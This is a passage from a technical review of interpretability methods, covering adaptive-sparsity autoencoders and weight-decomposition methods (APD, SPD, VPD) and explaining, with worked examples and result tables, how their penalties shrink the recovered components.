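A BatchTopK SAE gives an input more latents only if their activations are large. Two newer designs instead predict how many latents each input needs. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activations of the model under study. The predicted rating sets k within a chosen range. In an example on Pythia-160M, k rose from 103 for the simplest passages to 394 for the most complex.

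Yao and colleagues report better reconstructions than fixed-sparsity SAEs across ten language models. Their method removes the uniform budget, but researchers must choose a minimum and maximum k instead of a single value. The ratings also measure a text's complexity, which may not match the number of latents needed to reconstruct its activations.

SoftSAE learns k from the reconstruction error instead. A small network predicts a number k̂ for each input, and each latent's activation gets a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to k̂. A penalty keeps the average k̂ close to a target. Because the weights change smoothly, training can adjust k̂ by gradient descent.

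This again makes it possible to lower the measured sparsity without using fewer latents. Stępień and colleagues found that the SAE could store information in latents with tiny weights. A weight of 0.001 uses almost none of the budget, but a decoder vector 1,000 times longer would restore the latent's full contribution. Near the end of training, they therefore freeze the network that predicts k̂ and switch to ordinary top-k selection, so that each latent is either on or off.

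SoftSAE removes the uniform budget but still needs a target average, and it can use an auxiliary loss against dead latents. Training on Gemma-2-2B took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs. SoftSAE explained less variance than BatchTopK at both targets in the table, though it also used slightly fewer latents.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax instead of setting a target for the number of active latents. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. On ImageNet photographs, an average of 24 latents were active per image, and the paper uses this average to choose k for TopK SAEs.

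But sparsemax depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0.5 become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0. Doubling the scores turns off a latent even though their ratio is the same, so the average of 24 may partly reflect the scale the encoder learned.

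## Penalties on rank: Schatten norms in parameter decomposition

Methods that decompose weights have the same problem as SAEs. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), introduced by Braun and colleagues in January 2025, looks for low-rank components by penalising the size of their singular values. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking a component without reducing its rank. On toy models with a known correct answer, APD's components point in almost exactly the right directions but are about 7–11% too short. The penalty is the most likely cause, but no experiment has separated its effect from other possible causes.

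### How APD works

APD starts with components P₁ to P_C, each the same shape as the full set of weights to be decomposed, and trains them to minimise three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.

The minimality loss depends on which components the network uses on an input x. Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so APD estimates each component's effect from gradients. For each output f_o, it multiplies the gradient with respect to every weight by the component's value for that weight, then adds up the products. The attribution of component c is the root mean square of these sums over all outputs:

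A_c(x) = √( average over o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² ).

In a linear network, this is exactly how much the output would change if the component were removed. In other networks it approximates that change, and the approximation can be poor where gradients are very small.

APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions across a batch, as a BatchTopK SAE does with latents. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, for example, it keeps those with the 2,621 largest attributions. For each input, it adds up the selected components and runs the network again with only those weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this output and the original.

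The simplicity loss stands in for the total rank of the active components. With σ for a singular value, it is

simplicity loss = Σ σ^p,

where the sum covers every singular value of every matrix in the active components, and p is at most 1. This is the Schatten-p norm raised to the power p. The full loss is the faithfulness loss plus β times the minimality loss plus α times the simplicity loss.

### A lower penalty at the same rank

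Multiplying a matrix by 0.9 leaves its rank the same but multiplies the penalty by 0.9^p. The table shows how much the penalty falls for different values of p. The last column compares two ways of dividing up a matrix.

| p | Fall in penalty when the matrix shrinks by 10% | Penalty of a full-rank slice relative to a rank-one piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 3.16 |
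| 0.1 | 1.0% | 7.94 |

The ten-dimensional identity matrix, which copies its input, can be split into ten rank-one pieces that each copy one coordinate, or into ten slices that each copy the whole input at a tenth of its strength. Each rank-one piece has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1, while each slice has ten singular values of 0.1. At p = 1, the Schatten penalty is 1 for either a piece or a slice, although the slice has ten times the rank. Braun and colleagues used p = 1 or p = 0.9 in all their main experiments, so their penalty measured size much more than rank.

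The forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* reports tests of APD on an identity matrix, using random input vectors of equal length. When the minimality loss had little weight, APD divided the matrix into weak full-rank slices. The simplicity loss was low even though the components were not simple, and the active ones reconstructed the input poorly. When the minimality loss had more weight, the same components were consistently active. They were still high-rank, but they reconstructed the input well. The post describes this as a success because together these components form a single component that copies the input.

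If p was below 1, the slices weren't the best solution. In the ten-dimensional example with one active component, a slice leaves 81% of the input's squared length unexplained, while choosing the best rank-one piece for each input leaves about 62% on average, at a lower penalty. The loophole allowed a low simplicity loss at high rank, but training must also have failed to find a better solution.

### Soft-thresholding of singular values

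At p = 1, the penalty is the sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, used it to fill in missing entries of low-rank matrices, such as tables of film ratings. They describe it as, in some sense, the tightest convex approximation to rank. They also prove that the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − Y‖² + τ × (nuclear norm of X)

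has the same singular vectors as Y, with each singular value reduced by τ, or set to zero if it was smaller than τ. With τ = 1, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0. The rank falls from three to two, but the two remaining values are each too small by 1. This operation, called soft-thresholding, is what an L1 penalty does to activations. *Matrix Completion with Nonconvex Regularization* (2018) contrasts it with keeping the largest r singular values unchanged, which would give 5, 2 and 0.

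The nuclear norm causes this shrinkage only when training can trade accuracy for a lower penalty. The algorithm by Cai and colleagues subtracts τ from each singular value at every step, but it adds the remaining error in the known entries back to a working matrix. If every entry is known, τ is 1, and a singular value should be 3, the working value rises to 4, and subtracting 1 gives the right answer. This works because the known entries have to match exactly. In APD, an exact-match requirement would apply only to the sum of all the components, which can be correct while the active components are too small.

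### Scaling one factor against another

Computing a singular value decomposition at every training step would be slow, so APD stores each component's matrix as a sum of products uₘvₘᵀ and uses the penalty

Σ (‖uₘ‖ ‖vₘ‖)^p.

Making uₘ ten times longer and vₘ ten times shorter changes neither the matrix nor the penalty, so rescaling one factor against the other can't lower the penalty. Weighting the penalty by decoder length prevents the same kind of rescaling in an SAE. For one of their models, Braun and colleagues also reset one factor to length one at every step, but they expect other settings would work as well without the reset.

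The factorised penalty can be higher than the true one, because the same matrix has many factorisations. For example, splitting the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) into one piece per row gives a penalty of √2 + 1, or about 2.41, at p = 1. The sum of its singular values, about 1.62 and 0.62, is only 2.24. Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm*, prove that the lowest penalty over all factorisations is the sum of σ^p over the singular values σ, and that the singular value decomposition reaches it. Training can therefore lower the penalty to this value without changing the matrix, but any further reduction has to change the matrix.

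Giampouras and colleagues also give a version that replaces each product of lengths with (‖uₘ‖² + ‖vₘ‖²)/2. Unlike the product, this average changes when one factor is scaled up and the other scaled down to match. For a given product, it is lowest when the factors are equally long, where it equals the product. At p = 1 it is weight decay on both factors, so a method that drops the Schatten penalty but trains its factors with weight decay would still shrink singular values.

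A limited form of rescaling is possible between layers. If two weight matrices have a ReLU between them and no offsets, an active component can shrink its part of one matrix and enlarge its part of the other without changing the output. Singular values of 4 and 1 could become 2 and 2, which lowers the penalty at p = 1 from 5 to 4, the minimum this rescaling can reach. Other components would then have to compensate so that the components still sum to the original weights. For the networks where this might matter most, Braun and colleagues also trained the active components to match the activations after the ReLU, which discourages this rescaling.

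### Where the missing weight goes

If a component shrinks to 0.9 times its correct size, the sum of the components lacks a tenth of that component, and the faithfulness loss rises unless other components make up the difference. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) conclude in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD's faithfulness and simplicity losses conflict.

A spare component can reduce this conflict. The simplicity loss covers only active components, so a component that is never active can hold a tenth of every mechanism without adding to the penalty. On an input that uses one of these mechanisms, the main component's attribution is about nine times the spare's, so the spare normally stays inactive. APD runs often include spare components. Braun and colleagues used 50 components for a network with 40 features and 130 for one with 100 functions, because some components die during training.

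The missing weight can also go into components that are in use. Suppose two rank-one components each have a singular value of 1, are active equally often, and write in orthogonal directions. Moving a tenth of one into the other raises their total rank from two to three, but at p = 1 their penalties become 0.9 and 1.1, so the total penalty is still 2.

If the two directions overlap, however, the total can fall. In the pentagon that a network forms when it stores five features in two dimensions, non-adjacent features have a cosine of −0.81. Moving a tenth of one such feature into the other's component lowers the total penalty from 2 to about 1.96 at p = 1, though the rank still rises. At p = ½, the total rises to about 2.19. With p close to 1, the simplicity loss can therefore favour components that are too short and slightly mixed.

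Braun and colleagues built a network by hand to compute four functions. When they decomposed it, some of the output weights for two of the functions were missing from their own components and seemed to have moved into others. They chose this result from many runs, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. They suggest that the cause may be the training difficulties in this experiment, or that the simplicity loss penalises a mechanism too much when it is spread over several layers. For example, dividing a vector of length 1 equally between two layers gives two vectors of length 0.71, which raises the total penalty from 1 to 1.41 at p = 1.

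The 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model adds an extra component for each matrix, which holds whatever the other components leave out. The method always treats this component as unimportant and penalises its size, which pushes the other components to account for the full weights.

### Shrinkage in a toy model of superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the superposition model from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses its input with a matrix W and reconstructs it with the transpose of W and a ReLU. Each column of W matters only when its feature is active, so each correct component is a rank-one matrix with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition couldn't find these components, since it gives at most two pieces for a network with two hidden dimensions and five features.

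Two measurements compare each true column of W with the recovered column, which is the same column in the component that best matches its direction. One is the average cosine between the two columns. The other is the mean L2 ratio (ML2R), the average ratio of the recovered column's length to the true column's length. If the true column is (3, 4) and the recovered one is (2.7, 3.6), the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

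| Network | Cosine | ML2R | p | Active features per input | Components selected per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |

These cosines correspond to angles of about 4° and 5°, so APD found nearly the right directions. The components were too short even though their sum matched W, so the missing weight must have been in other components. The network uses W twice, so the shortening applies twice. If only one component is active and its column is 0.893 times the correct length, the signal for its feature is about 20% too weak before the offset and ReLU.

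ML2R is an average, so it doesn't show whether every column shrank equally. A value of 0.935 could mean that all 40 columns lost 6.5% of their length, or that two or three columns were almost entirely missing from the components that matched them. ML2R also matches components to columns by direction alone, so if a tiny fragment's direction were slightly closer to the column's than the main component's was, ML2R would measure the fragment.

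### One function spread over several components

The compressed-computation model has 50 neurons but computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input feature. Most functions therefore use several neurons, and most neurons serve several functions. APD found a component for each function that used the same neurons as the original network, but the neurons' contributions were too small.

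Braun and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution by multiplying the strength of its connection from an input feature by the strength of its connection to the corresponding output. If both shrank by 10%, the contribution would fall by 19%. They did not report ML2R for this model, and its shrinkage isn't directly comparable with that of the superposition models.

They attribute much of it to batch top-k. An average of one feature is active per input, but they selected an average of 1.28 components so that there would almost always be enough. APD used the extra selections to spread some functions over several components. On inputs with a single active feature, the selected components together reproduced the original output well for every function, but the highest-ranked component alone gave a large error for some functions.

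Lowering k to 1 reduced the number of functions spread in this way, but more components then computed two complete functions. Combining functions can keep the output accurate when an input has more active features than selected components. A further test removed half the components but kept the ones for the active features. This usually changed the output very little, but the error was sometimes large because some removed components held part of a second function.

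Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that APD had also divided the network's output matrix wrongly. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function, while their own method treated the whole matrix as a single rank-50 mechanism that every function uses. They also blame this on a poor choice of k. If they are right, part of the apparent shrinkage comes from assigning each function a separate part of a matrix that all the functions use as a whole.

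### Separating the possible causes

Braun and colleagues speculate that components shrink because of a trade-off between the minimality loss and the Schatten penalty. For the superposition models, they also suspect interference between features, which adds noise to the original network's output. Each component may then learn small amounts of other mechanisms to reproduce that noise.

The difference between the two superposition models fits this idea. In the smaller model, the root-mean-square cosine between features is 0.61 if they form a regular pentagon. In the larger one, which has 40 features in ten dimensions, it can be as low as 0.28, and that model did shrink less. But the two experiments also used different values of p, k, α and β, so the comparison doesn't isolate interference. Interference can't be the whole explanation, because the successor to APD brought ML2R close to 1 on the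 same kinds of network. That method dropped the Schatten penalty, top-k selection and gradient attributions together, so its result doesn't show which of them was responsible for the shrinkage.

The evidence for batch top-k is also incomplete. In the compressed-computation model, k was higher than the average number of active features, but it was lower in both superposition models, so having too many active components is unlikely to explain the superposition models' shrinkage. In a two-layer version of the compressed-computation model, Braun and colleagues kept k at 1.28 but limited each component to rank one in each layer. This almost completely stopped functions from spreading over several components, so a high k isn't enough to cause the problem.

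Bushnaq and colleagues identify the penalty on singular values as the cause, and the theory supports them. Training can lower any such penalty by shrinking active components, and the identity-matrix test shows that APD can converge to solutions with small, high-rank components. The causes may also work together. In the pentagon example, the penalty favours mixing only because the features overlap.

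An experiment could separate these causes by starting from the correct components and recording whether they shrink. It would vary whether the Schatten penalty is applied, whether components are chosen by top-k or from the exact list for each input's active features, and whether the network's features overlap. Testing all eight combinations would also show how these factors interact. If the penalty is the main cause, ML2R should stay near 1 in every run without it and fall further below 1 as α increases in the runs with it.

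### Lower powers, ratios and fixed ranks

A smaller p brings the penalty closer to rank and weakens the incentive to shrink large singular values. But when p is below 1, training can get stuck in poor solutions, as in SAEs. Giampouras and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, storing the matrix as factors doesn't add local minima, but the ones the penalty already has remain. The slope of σ^p also becomes infinite as σ approaches zero, so *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* recommends adding a small constant to keep the gradients stable. Braun and colleagues say that changing p tended not to affect their results much, but they did not test this systematically.

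The same post describes an experiment that divides the Schatten norm by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Shrinking a whole component then has no effect on the simplicity loss. With little weight on the minimality loss, the active components became visibly low-rank but still reconstructed the input poorly. Like L1/L2 for activations, this ratio can also fall without any singular value reaching zero. The post presents it as an interesting comparison and does not recommend it as a replacement.

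Fixing the rank in advance removes the need for a penalty on singular values. A rank-one component also takes much less memory. Storing a 50-by-1,000 matrix normally takes 50,000 numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,050. In a post about APD, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, its developers report that limiting the rank tends to make training more stable.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the rank. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) sets both the rank and the number of components by hand. For a network that squares each of five inputs, five rank-two components captured the five separate functions but left a reconstruction error of 32%, probably in part because too few components could be active at once. Three rank-one components covered only three of the inputs.

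If every component has rank one, a higher-rank mechanism has to appear as several components, which researchers then need to group. A rank of one also doesn't guarantee a single function. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that some rank-one components in their language model took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the component's input direction or against it. Vigouroux and Sharkey apply the rank limit selectively, keeping one high-rank component to handle all the inputs they don't want to study.

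## Penalising the use of a component instead of its size

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaces APD's penalty on singular values with a penalty on a learned estimate of whether the network needs a component on a given input, so making the component smaller doesn't lower the penalty. On toy models with known answers, this brings the components close to their correct lengths. The penalty still causes shrinkage, but mostly in the importance estimates, where it does less harm. A 2026 successor applies the same idea to a small language model. It needs few components per token, but removing components it treats as unimportant can still change the output drastically if an optimiser chooses which ones to remove.

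### Random masks

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD in June 2025. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each is the product of an output direction u and an input direction v:

W ≈ Σ uvᵀ.

SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms in superposition. Researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards to find mechanisms that have a higher rank or span several layers. As in APD, a faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

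For each subcomponent and each input, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. 0 means removing any part of the subcomponent should leave the original network's output unchanged, and 1 means computing that output requires all of it. The small network receives only v · x, which measures how far the matrix's input x points along the subcomponent's input direction v.

Training tests these predictions by removing random amounts. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

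m = g + (1 − g) r.

The mask lies between g and 1, so it is always 1 when g is 1 and can be anything from 0 to 1 when g is 0. The network then runs with the masked weights, and the reconstruction loss measures how far its output is from the original output. A second version of this loss masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.

These losses alone would allow an importance of 1 for everything, so SPD adds the penalty

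β Σ g^p.

In SPD, the exponent p can be above 1, which wouldn't work in an SAE. With p = 2, an SAE could split a latent with activation 1 into two identical latents with activation ½, and the penalty would fall from 1 to ½. If SPD splits a subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both, so each half keeps an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

### Why smaller weights gain nothing

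Suppose training multiplies a correctly sized subcomponent by 0.9. With p = 1, APD's simplicity loss would fall by 10%. SPD's penalty would stay the same because it depends on g, not on the weights. The reconstruction would get worse on every input that needs the subcomponent, and the subcomponents would no longer add up to the original weights.

In APD, an inactive spare component could hold the missing tenth without adding to the penalty. SPD applies a random mask even to a subcomponent with zero importance, so a spare one would restore a different fraction of the missing tenth each time. The sum of the weights would be correct, but the reconstruction would be worse than before, and the penalty would be no lower.

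The random masks also stop training from rescaling the importances. If the mask were simply equal to g, training could double a subcomponent and halve its importance from 1 to 0.5. The output would stay the same, and with p = 1 the penalty would halve. A spare subcomponent with zero importance could cancel the excess weight, so the faithfulness loss wouldn't rise. With random masks, the doubled subcomponent has a mask between 0.5 and 1, so its strength varies between one and two times the correct value, and the output is usually too large. Gated SAEs also separate whether a part is in use from how strong it is, and their auxiliary loss fixes the scale of the gate scores in a similar way.

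All this assumes that u and v have no weight decay, since decay on both factors acts like a penalty on singular values. The SPD paper used Adam and doesn't mention weight decay, and its 2026 successor sets weight decay to zero.

### Lengths on the toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the superposition models that Braun and colleagues used for APD. ML2R was 0.993 for five features in two dimensions and 1.010 for 40 features in ten dimensions, compared with 0.893 and 0.935 for APD. SPD's average cosine with the true columns was 1.000 on both models. The run on the smaller model started with 20 subcomponents. Five learned one column each, and the other 15 ended up with almost no weight.

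They also made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the model's two uses of W. In the smaller model, a correct decomposition has five subcomponents for W, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix, both needed for every input. SPD found all seven, but APD did not find the correct mechanisms. ML2R for W was 0.992 in the smaller model and 1.031 in the larger one, whose subcomponents were therefore about 3% too long.

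A similar overshoot appeared in a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons divided between two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each neuron's contribution to each function in the original network with its contribution in the matching subcomponent. The two matched closely in the one- and three-layer versions, but in the two-layer version the subcomponents' contributions tended to be slightly too large. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why, but suspect poor training settings. The results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random starting point.

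The random masks themselves may push weights upward. Suppose a subcomponent should contribute 1 and has an importance g slightly below 1. Its mask is then below 1 on average, so the reconstruction loss favours a longer subcomponent to make up for this. Considering only the squared error, the best length is

3(1 + g) / (2(1 + g + g²))

times the correct one. That is about 1.03 for g = 0.95 and 1.08 for g = 0.85. The faithfulness loss pulls the other way, so any real overshoot should be smaller. This doesn't explain why the two-layer network differs from the other two, and no experiment has tested it.

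The comparison with APD also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the Schatten penalty, because SPD removes top-k selection and gradient attributions as well. Bushnaq and colleagues credit all of these changes for SPD's better results. They say gradients now reach every subcomponent on almost every input, so a subcomponent wrongly given an importance of zero can recover.

### Shrinkage in the importance values

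The penalty on g affects importances much as an L1 penalty affects activations. Suppose that removing a subcomponent completely would change the output by a vector of squared length K, and that the change is proportional to the amount removed. With a mask drawn evenly between g and 1, the average squared error is K(1 − g)²/3. If p = 1, the loss is

K(1 − g)²/3 + βg,

which is lowest at

g = 1 − 3β/(2K),

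or at zero if this is negative. With β = 0.1, a subcomponent with K = 3 gets an importance of 0.95, one with K = 1 gets 0.85, and one with K = 0.3 gets 0.5. Subcomponents with K at or below 0.15 get zero. So the same coefficient that turns off unimportant subcomponents also lowers the importance of those that the network needs, and weaker ones lose more.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this shrinkage but consider it mostly harmless, because g only sets the lowest value the mask can take. An importance of 0.95 means removing up to 5% of the subcomponent shouldn't affect the output much. Nobody has to remove that 5%, and the subcomponent keeps its full length. In an SAE, by contrast, a shrunken activation goes directly into the reconstruction.

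This reasoning works for values near 1 but not for much lower ones. On the one-layer network that computes 100 functions, a large β pushed the importances of needed subcomponents far below 1, and the reconstruction losses became high. With an importance of 0.5, for instance, the mask scales the subcomponent to three quarters of its strength on average during training. With a small β, many subcomponents counted as important for a single function. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs, and lowering β if they don't.

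### Negative importances

In the run with a large β, SPD also split the network's output matrix into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one for each function, when it should have found 50 that always act together. This looked like a limitation of the method, since a stronger push for sparsity seemed to produce parts that the network doesn't have.

The cause was mostly a detail of the importance function. To keep g between 0 and 1, SPD passes the small network's output z through a hard sigmoid, which clips values outside this range. The function is flat where it clips, so an importance stuck at zero would get no gradient. SPD therefore used a "leaky" version with a slope of 0.01 below zero when it computed the masks. An output of −10 then gave an importance of −0.1, so the masks could take any value from −0.1 to 1.

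A negative mask flips a subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. Negative importances didn't add to the penalty, because it used a different version of the sigmoid that is exactly zero for negative z. Bushnaq and colleagues had expected slightly negative masks to be safe, reasoning that scaling an unused subcomponent slightly below zero shouldn't matter.

In the 2026 work, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks made training unstable. They now set the importance to exactly zero for negative z and use an artificial gradient there, as JumpReLU SAEs do at their thresholds. The gradient passes through only when it would raise z, so z doesn't keep drifting down. With this change, the splitting at large β largely disappears. They don't say whether the importances of needed subcomponents also recover. The calculation above suggests that these importances would still fall, because it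 doesn't involve negative masks.

### SPD on transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to models that process sequences. In the original version, two tokens with the same activation get the same importance, even if the model later uses only one of them. The paper added a small attention layer so that the importance function could use information from the other tokens. It also added a reconstruction loss with masks exactly equal to the importances. On its own, this loss would allow training to rescale importances and weights against each other, but the paper also kept the random masks and the faithfulness loss.

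They first decomposed a two-layer toy transformer trained on a copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. SPD found the expected two-step mechanism, using a single subcomponent in five of the six matrices it decomposed. The sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens, used 11 subcomponents in total and about five at a time.

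They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of two subcomponents that responded to Bryant's name, or of one that responded to "Woods", made the model much less likely to predict the right sport in that athlete's sentence and had little effect on the other sentence.

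Using so little data creates another way to lower the penalty. Most of the model's weights aren't needed for these two sentences, so training can use the unimportant subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the same output. This lowers the penalty and the number of active subcomponents, but the circuit isn't the one in the original model. To discourage this, Christensen and Riggs Smith mask a random subset of layers at a time, so that a new circuit can't rely on its other parts being present.

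They also point out that the count can be too low in attention layers. If no query or key subcomponents are active, the layer still attends equally to every token. This is a computation, but it adds nothing to the count.

### Remainders and adversarial masks

adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, extends SPD to a full four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. VPD decomposes its 24 attention and MLP matrices, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. The importance function is itself a transformer, which sees the model's activations at every layer and every position.

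VPD replaces SPD's faithfulness loss with a remainder component for each matrix, defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and remainder always sum exactly to the original matrix. Training masks the remainder like any other unimportant part, which makes the reconstruction worse if the remainder contains anything the model needs. VPD also penalises the remainder's size, but the method should aim to lower this size penalty, because a smaller remainder means that the subcomponents account for more of the matrix.

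The other change to the masks addresses a weakness of random masks. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each change an output slightly, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With random masks, these changes mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.03. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones would give a total of 0.5, but random masks would almost never produce this combination.

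VPD therefore also trains against adversarial masks, which an optimiser adjusts to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The optimiser can't push any mask below its subcomponent's importance. Restarting this search for every batch would be slow, so training keeps one set of masks across batches and updates it with three optimiser steps per batch.

Requiring complete robustness to such masks would be too strict. In the same example, the small changes of ±0.01 might only be interference from mechanisms in superposition that the model isn't using, and calling all 100 subcomponents important would defeat the purpose of the method. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same settings for every input in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting interference on one input. They don't have a firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

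### Two mechanisms in one rank-one matrix

SPD had no separate penalty for simplicity because rank-one matrices seemed simple enough. But two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a rank-one matrix, for example if they write in the same direction, and the penalty on importance doesn't favour separating them. If one is needed at 500 positions in a batch and the other at 500 different positions, the penalty is the same for one combined subcomponent as for two separate ones, because both options give a total of 1,000 important uses. If both mechanisms were ever needed at the same position, the combined subcomponent would have the lower penalty.

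Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme theoretical case, in which layers of width 21 contain 64 rank-one circuits and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and those in the same group share all their input neurons or all their output neurons, so each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents would satisfy the rank constraint and give the lowest penalty, but each would implement eight different circuits.

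VPD adds a frequency penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of uses. If s is the sum of g^p for one subcomponent over a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s).

In the example with 500 positions each and importances of 1, the combined subcomponent gives 1,000 × 9.97, or about 9,970, and the two separate ones give 2 × 500 × 8.97, or about 8,970. Halving how often a subcomponent is important lowers this term by roughly one unit per use. VPD gives the term half the weight of the ordinary importance penalty, so separating the two mechanisms lowers the combined penalty by about 8%.

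The formula has a justification based on description length. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error each time the model uses it. A subcomponent used twice as often causes twice the total error, so it needs more precise weights to stay within the same limit. If the error grows with the square of the size of the rounding, each doubling in use requires half a bit more per weight. The number of bits per weight therefore grows with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is used. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best one.

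The frequency penalty depends only on importances, so shrinking the weights doesn't lower it. But it does push importances down, which adds to the shrinkage the ordinary penalty already causes. VPD reduces this problem by lowering p from 2 to 0.4 during training. The slope of g^p at g = 1 is p, so by the end the ordinary penalty pushes importances away from 1 a fifth as hard as at the start.

The penalty might also split a single mechanism that serves two kinds of input, if those inputs point in different enough directions that the model needs only one half at a time. And it doesn't seem to remove all mixed subcomponents. One in the final decomposition is active on female names and other text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

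### Putting activations on the same scale

Importance measures whether the model needs a subcomponent for its final output. A subcomponent can also respond strongly to an input and have its effect cancelled in a later layer, so Bushnaq and colleagues define a second, more local measure, the subcomponent activation:

‖u‖ (v · x).

They multiply v · x by the length of u because VPD doesn't fix the length of either vector. Lengthening u and shortening v by the same factor leaves the matrix uvᵀ unchanged but makes v · x smaller, so two subcomponents with the same effect could seem to respond very differently. The product of v · x and the length of u stays the same under this rescaling, and its absolute value is the length of the vector that the subcomponent writes. Olah and colleagues weighted SAE activations by decoder length for the same reason. The rescaling lowered the training penalty in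 an SAE, but in VPD it only affects how researchers read the results.

### Results on a language model

At the end of training, 9,972 of the subcomponents were live, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted the next token with different masks and without the remainder components. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same cross-entropy.

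| Masks | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks set to 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original model, but not that each one has the right length. APD's components also added up correctly but were individually too short. A language model has no known correct columns to compare with, so nobody has measured ML2R for VPD here.

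The table gives a rough measure of how much the importances have shrunk. Using the importances directly as masks raises cross-entropy by 0.28. Rounding every importance above zero up to 1 restores the subcomponents already in use to full strength and removes 0.05 of the increase. The other 0.23 comes almost entirely from leaving out subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant. These matter together, even if each one matters little, and random masks do better than rounding because they partly restore each of them.

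A compute figure of around 10% is similar to the one Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an SAE in a single layer, whereas VPD replaces all four layers. The models differ too much in size and training for this to show much about which method is better. Transcoders trained on the same model as VPD allow a more direct comparison. With standard training, they gave worse predictions than VPD at the same number of active parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the model's final output, as VPD is, the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but their errors rose sharply under other conditions, while VPD's changed little.

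Starting with more subcomponents doesn't lead to finer splitting either. With anywhere from half to four times as many at the start, VPD ended up with about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that fired at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. Narrow, specialised subcomponents don't help VPD because the masks would partly switch on those that an input doesn't need, which would distort the output.

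Separate training runs agree only partly on what the subcomponents are. Across random starts, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for outputs and 0.52 for inputs. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained the standard way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, in which case agreement between runs would be a poor test.

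The clearest weakness appears under long adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and rises as they differ more. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can do more than half as much damage as removing everything.

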